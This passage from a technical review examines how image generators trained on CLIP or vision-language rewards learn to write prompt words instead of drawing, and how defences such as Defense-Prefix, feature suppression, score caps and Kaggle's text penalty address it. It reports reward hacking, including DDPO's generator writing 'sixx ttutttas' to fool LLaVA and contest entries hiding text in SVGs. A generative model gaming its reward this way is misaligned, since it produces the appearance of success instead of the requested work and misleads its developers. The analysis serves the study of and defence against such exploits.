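Here x̄ is the image vector of the photo with the wrong word, w<sub>j</sub> is the text vector of class j with the prefix, y is the right class, and τ is a constant from CLIP's own training. If a photo shows a dog with "bird" written on it, the first term pushes "DP dog" closer to the photo than "DP bird". The second term keeps CLIP's class probabilities for the clean photo similar without the prefix (p) and with it (p<sub>DP</sub>), so that "DP dog" still means a dog. Without that term, the prefix's average accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

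Two earlier defences, the "forget to spell" projection and PAINT, reduced accuracy on ordinary photos more than the prefix did. PAINT retrains the image encoder on photos with wrong words written on them and averages the new weights with the old ones.

| Method | Ordinary photos | Wrong word added by computer | Wrong word on a real label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| "Forget to spell" | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
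| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

About a quarter of the prefix's gain on real labels may have little to do with learning to resist attacks. A prefix trained with only the second term, which doesn't use the photos with wrong words, still raised accuracy on real labels from 46.8% to 51.2%.

Azuma and Matsui also tried the prefix in VQGAN+CLIP. With plain CLIP, the program put the words "peas", "corn" and "flower" in its pictures of those things. With the prefix, the pictures still showed the right things, but nonsense strings replaced the words. The prefix thus seems to have stopped the program from copying prompt words but not from adding text. Counting only copied prompt words would make the prefix look completely successful, even though users would still get unwanted lettering. The evidence is a handful of sample images, with no count of how often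 letters appeared.

It is also unclear how to use the prefix with longer prompts. The researchers tested it before a single class name, and moving it to the end of the sentence lowered accuracy on real labels from 64.5% to 55.7%, so its position matters. A prompt like "a dolphin riding a bike" has two nouns, and they didn't test whether each would need its own prefix.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, changed the image encoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector x from a long list of features, most of which are inactive for any given input:

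$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

Each feature has a fixed direction n<sub>j</sub> and a strength f<sub>j</sub>(x), and b is a constant vector. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as blond hair or printed text. The researchers used 49,152 features to rebuild vectors of 768 numbers taken from the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32.

To find the features for text, researchers compared ImageNet photos with copies that had words added. They selected every feature whose average strength was more than 1 higher in the copies, then added features that pointed in similar directions. Setting these 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 percentage points.

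They compared this method with Defense-Prefix on three sets of photographs of objects with wrong labels:

| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 photos) | PAINT's set (110 photos) | Materzyńska and colleagues' set (171 photos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed text features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The two defences work about equally well, since the one-point difference on PAINT's set is about one photo. The defences are easy to combine because one changes the text vector and the other changes the image vector, but combining them clearly helped only on the last set. On RTA-100, the largest set, the combination was no better than the prefix alone.

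These percentages can be compared only with others from the same study. Azuma and Matsui also tested plain CLIP with ViT-B/32 on the same three sets and found that it was right just 47%, 50% and 43% of the time.

*SpectralCLIP* (2024) is closer to using CLIP as a reward, because it is meant to improve images optimized for CLIP. In text-guided style transfer, a program repaints a photo to match a described style, and it often scatters written words over the result. SpectralCLIP treats the sequence of CLIP's patch vectors as a signal made of slow and fast variations, and removes the frequency bands where written words and other common artifacts are strongest. Those bands probably also contain information about objects. Losing that information matters little in style transfer, where the original photo supplies the objects, but it could hurt a generator that has to draw them.

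No published study seems to have used any of these repairs as the reward for training a modern diffusion or flow-matching model. The same seems true of Dyslexify, which switches off the attention heads that carry text. Accuracy on photos with wrong words written in them doesn't show how much a correct word still raises the score.

### Capping the score

Another approach leaves CLIP as it is and limits how much reward its score can bring. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, did this when they trained Promptist, a small language model that rewrites a user's prompt to get a more attractive picture from Stable Diffusion. CLIP compares the resulting image i with the user's original prompt x, and the reward for relevance is

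$$f_{\text{rel}}(x,i)=\min\big(20\cos(x,i)-5.6,\;0\big)$$

The expression in brackets is zero at a cosine similarity of 0.28. Each 0.01 below that lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and any similarity above it adds nothing. The rest of the reward is the increase in an aesthetic score, which has no cap, minus a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour.

The effect of the cap on writing depends on how well the picture already scores. Suppose that writing a prompt word adds 0.035 to the similarity, as matching words did on average in Lin and colleagues' web images:

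| Similarity without the word | Similarity with the word | Reward gained without a cap | Reward gained with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.255 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.26 | 0.295 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.28 | 0.315 | 0.70 | 0 |

The cap removes the incentive to add a written label to a picture that already fits the prompt. It leaves the full incentive to write words instead of drawing when the picture is poor, which is when that incentive is strongest. The cap also limits the reward from adversarial features, because an adversarial image with a similarity of 0.55 gets the same reward as an ordinary picture with 0.28. However, it also gives no extra reward for better drawing once a picture reaches the cap.

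In Promptist's training, much of the optimization pressure seems to have moved to the aesthetic score. On prompts from real users, average similarity fell from 0.28 with the original prompts to 0.26 with Promptist's versions, while the aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26. Under the reward formula, the drop in similarity lowered the reward by about 0.4 points, and the higher aesthetic score raised it by 0.79. Promptist raised the aesthetic score mostly by adding style terms such as "digital painting" and "concept art". Three human raters generally found the new images more pleasing, so the higher score reflected at least some real improvement.

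Hao and colleagues didn't compare the capped reward with an uncapped one or count the written words in the images, so their results don't show whether a cap reduces writing. Promptist also changes only the prompt and leaves Stable Diffusion's weights fixed, so a generator trained directly on a capped CLIP score might behave differently.

The right cap also depends on the scorer and perhaps on the prompt. Hao and colleagues set theirs at 0.28 but observed that images were already relevant enough at around 0.26. SigLIP's scores can be much lower than CLIP's, so a cap of 0.28 might never take effect with SigLIP.

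### Penalizing any text in the picture

A reward can also include a check for text. Rodriguez and colleagues used a script to delete text elements from the code of SVG drawings, but such a script would miss letters drawn as ordinary shapes. A check on the finished picture can catch those too.

Kaggle used such a check in its 2025 machine-learning contest "Drawing with LLMs", where competitors submitted programs that turned written descriptions into SVG drawings. Ansah lists the main rules in *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*. Each drawing could be at most 10,000 bytes, use only approved SVG elements, and contain no embedded photos or outside data.

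A copy of one version of the scoring code is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. In this version, Google's vision-language model PaliGemma 2 answers multiple-choice questions about the drawing, such as whether it contains a red circle. The question score q is the average probability it gives to the right answers. A predictor built on CLIP's image vector supplies an aesthetic score a, scaled to run from 0 to 1, without using the description. PaliGemma 2 also transcribes any text in the drawing, and n is the number of characters it finds. The final score is

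$$\frac{1.25\,q\,a}{0.25\,q+a}\times\min\big(1,\;e^{\,4-n}\big)$$

The fraction is a weighted harmonic mean in which the question score has four times the weight of the aesthetic score. The other factor is the penalty for text. The first four characters are not penalized, perhaps because the model sometimes mistakes shapes for letters, and every further character divides the score by about 2.7. Five characters leave 37% of the score, six leave 14%, and ten leave 0.25%. If PaliGemma 2 transcribed the labels correctly, a drawing of a turtle labeled "turtle" would lose 86% of its score, while a drawing of a cat labeled "cat" would lose nothing.

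Like Chen and colleagues' ban on text in SVG code, this penalty multiplies the whole score, so adding a label can't easily raise that score, even if it improves the answers.

The code also includes protection against adversarial patterns. Before asking the questions and computing the aesthetic score, it crops the drawing slightly, compresses it and applies several filters that remove fine detail. The text check uses a version that is only cropped and compressed, which should make small letters easier to find. But because the questions and the text check use different versions, text could in principle affect one more than the other.

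The penalty apparently didn't stop competitors from using text. According to one competitor's public repository, the first- and second-place entries hid text in their SVG drawings, while the third- and fifth-place entries optimized the aesthetic score directly. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish how many points the hidden text added.

The aesthetic score was an attractive target because, under this formula, raising it increases the total even if the drawing fits its description no better. For a drawing with a question score of 0.8, raising the aesthetic score from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the total from 0.71 to 0.78.

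People designed these exploits, so they show that the scoring has weaknesses, but not that a generator would find the same exploits during training. Ansah trained a model for the contest with reinforcement learning, using a reward that included similarity from the image-text model BLIP. He mentions occasional reward hacking, in which the model found ways to raise its reward without drawing better, but doesn't say whether any of these involved text.

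### Replacing CLIP with a vision-language judge

A vision-language judge can be open to the same exploit, as Black and colleagues found in 2023 with DDPO, their reinforcement-learning method. In their main version of this reward, LLaVA described each image and another network compared the description with the prompt, so any image that made LLaVA produce the right words could get a high reward.

When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling that number. One picture that was supposed to show six turtles showed eight, under the text "sixx ttutttas". Writing a rough "six" was evidently easier for the generator than drawing exactly six turtles, and LLaVA accepted it as correct.

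The misspelling also affects detection. Wang and colleagues' rule for counting copied words would miss "sixx ttutttas" if the prompt contained "six turtles", because it is spelled too differently. Kaggle's penalty counts all characters, whatever they spell, so it would remove nearly the whole score if the software transcribed the text.

Replacing a CLIP score with LLaVA doesn't remove CLIP from the reward, because LLaVA gets its information about the image from a CLIP encoder. But the switch does change which repairs can help. Defense-Prefix alters the text given to CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use. Dyslexify protects only the image encoder's summary token, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Suppressing text features might work, but developers would have to do it in the patch vectors of the layer LLaVA uses, and Joseph and colleagues tested the method only on CLIP as a classifier.

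Newer judges such as GPT-4o were better at ignoring false labels in SCAM. However, a generator usually writes the correct word, so there is no contradiction for the judge to detect.

The evidence from reward use is less reassuring. Ran and colleagues' model wrote the names of requested objects into its drawings even though one of the judge's criteria penalized this. If the Kaggle winners' account is right, hidden text also helped raise scores from PaliGemma 2 in 2025. Neither case shows how many points a correct label adds, and no published test seems to have compared current judges' scores for the same generated pictures with and without the label.

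Developers can ask a judge directly about unrequested text, but this only helps if the answer carries enough weight in the score. A judge also needs more computation than CLIP. The version of PaliGemma 2 that Kaggle used has about ten billion parameters, compared with about 0.4 billion for CLIP ViT-L/14, and the contest's code stored each weight in only four bits to save memory.

### When the prompt asks for text

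A scorer that ignores all writing can't distinguish a stop sign that reads "STOP" from a blank red octagon. A penalty on all text is worse for prompts that call for writing, because it gives the blank sign the higher reward.

About 11% of the PickScore test prompts that Wang and colleagues sorted either say what text should appear or name an object that carries text. Kaggle's near-ban on text would have been a poor choice for these prompts. It suits descriptions like "purple pyramids spiraling around a bronze cone", one of the prompts in Ansah's paper, because they don't call for any text.

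A more selective penalty would apply only to text the prompt didn't request. Software can easily identify requested text in quotation marks, but a prompt such as "The dawn of a new day" is ambiguous. It could describe a scene or give a slogan to write in the image, and the penalty's designer would have to assume one or the other.

Developers could also score pictures with a version of CLIP that ignores writing and use OCR to reward requested text separately. Flow-GRPO already uses OCR this way, but the copying in Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that such a reward may itself encourage unrequested words. If so, the OCR reward would also need to cover prompts that don't call for text and give its highest score to pictures that contain none.
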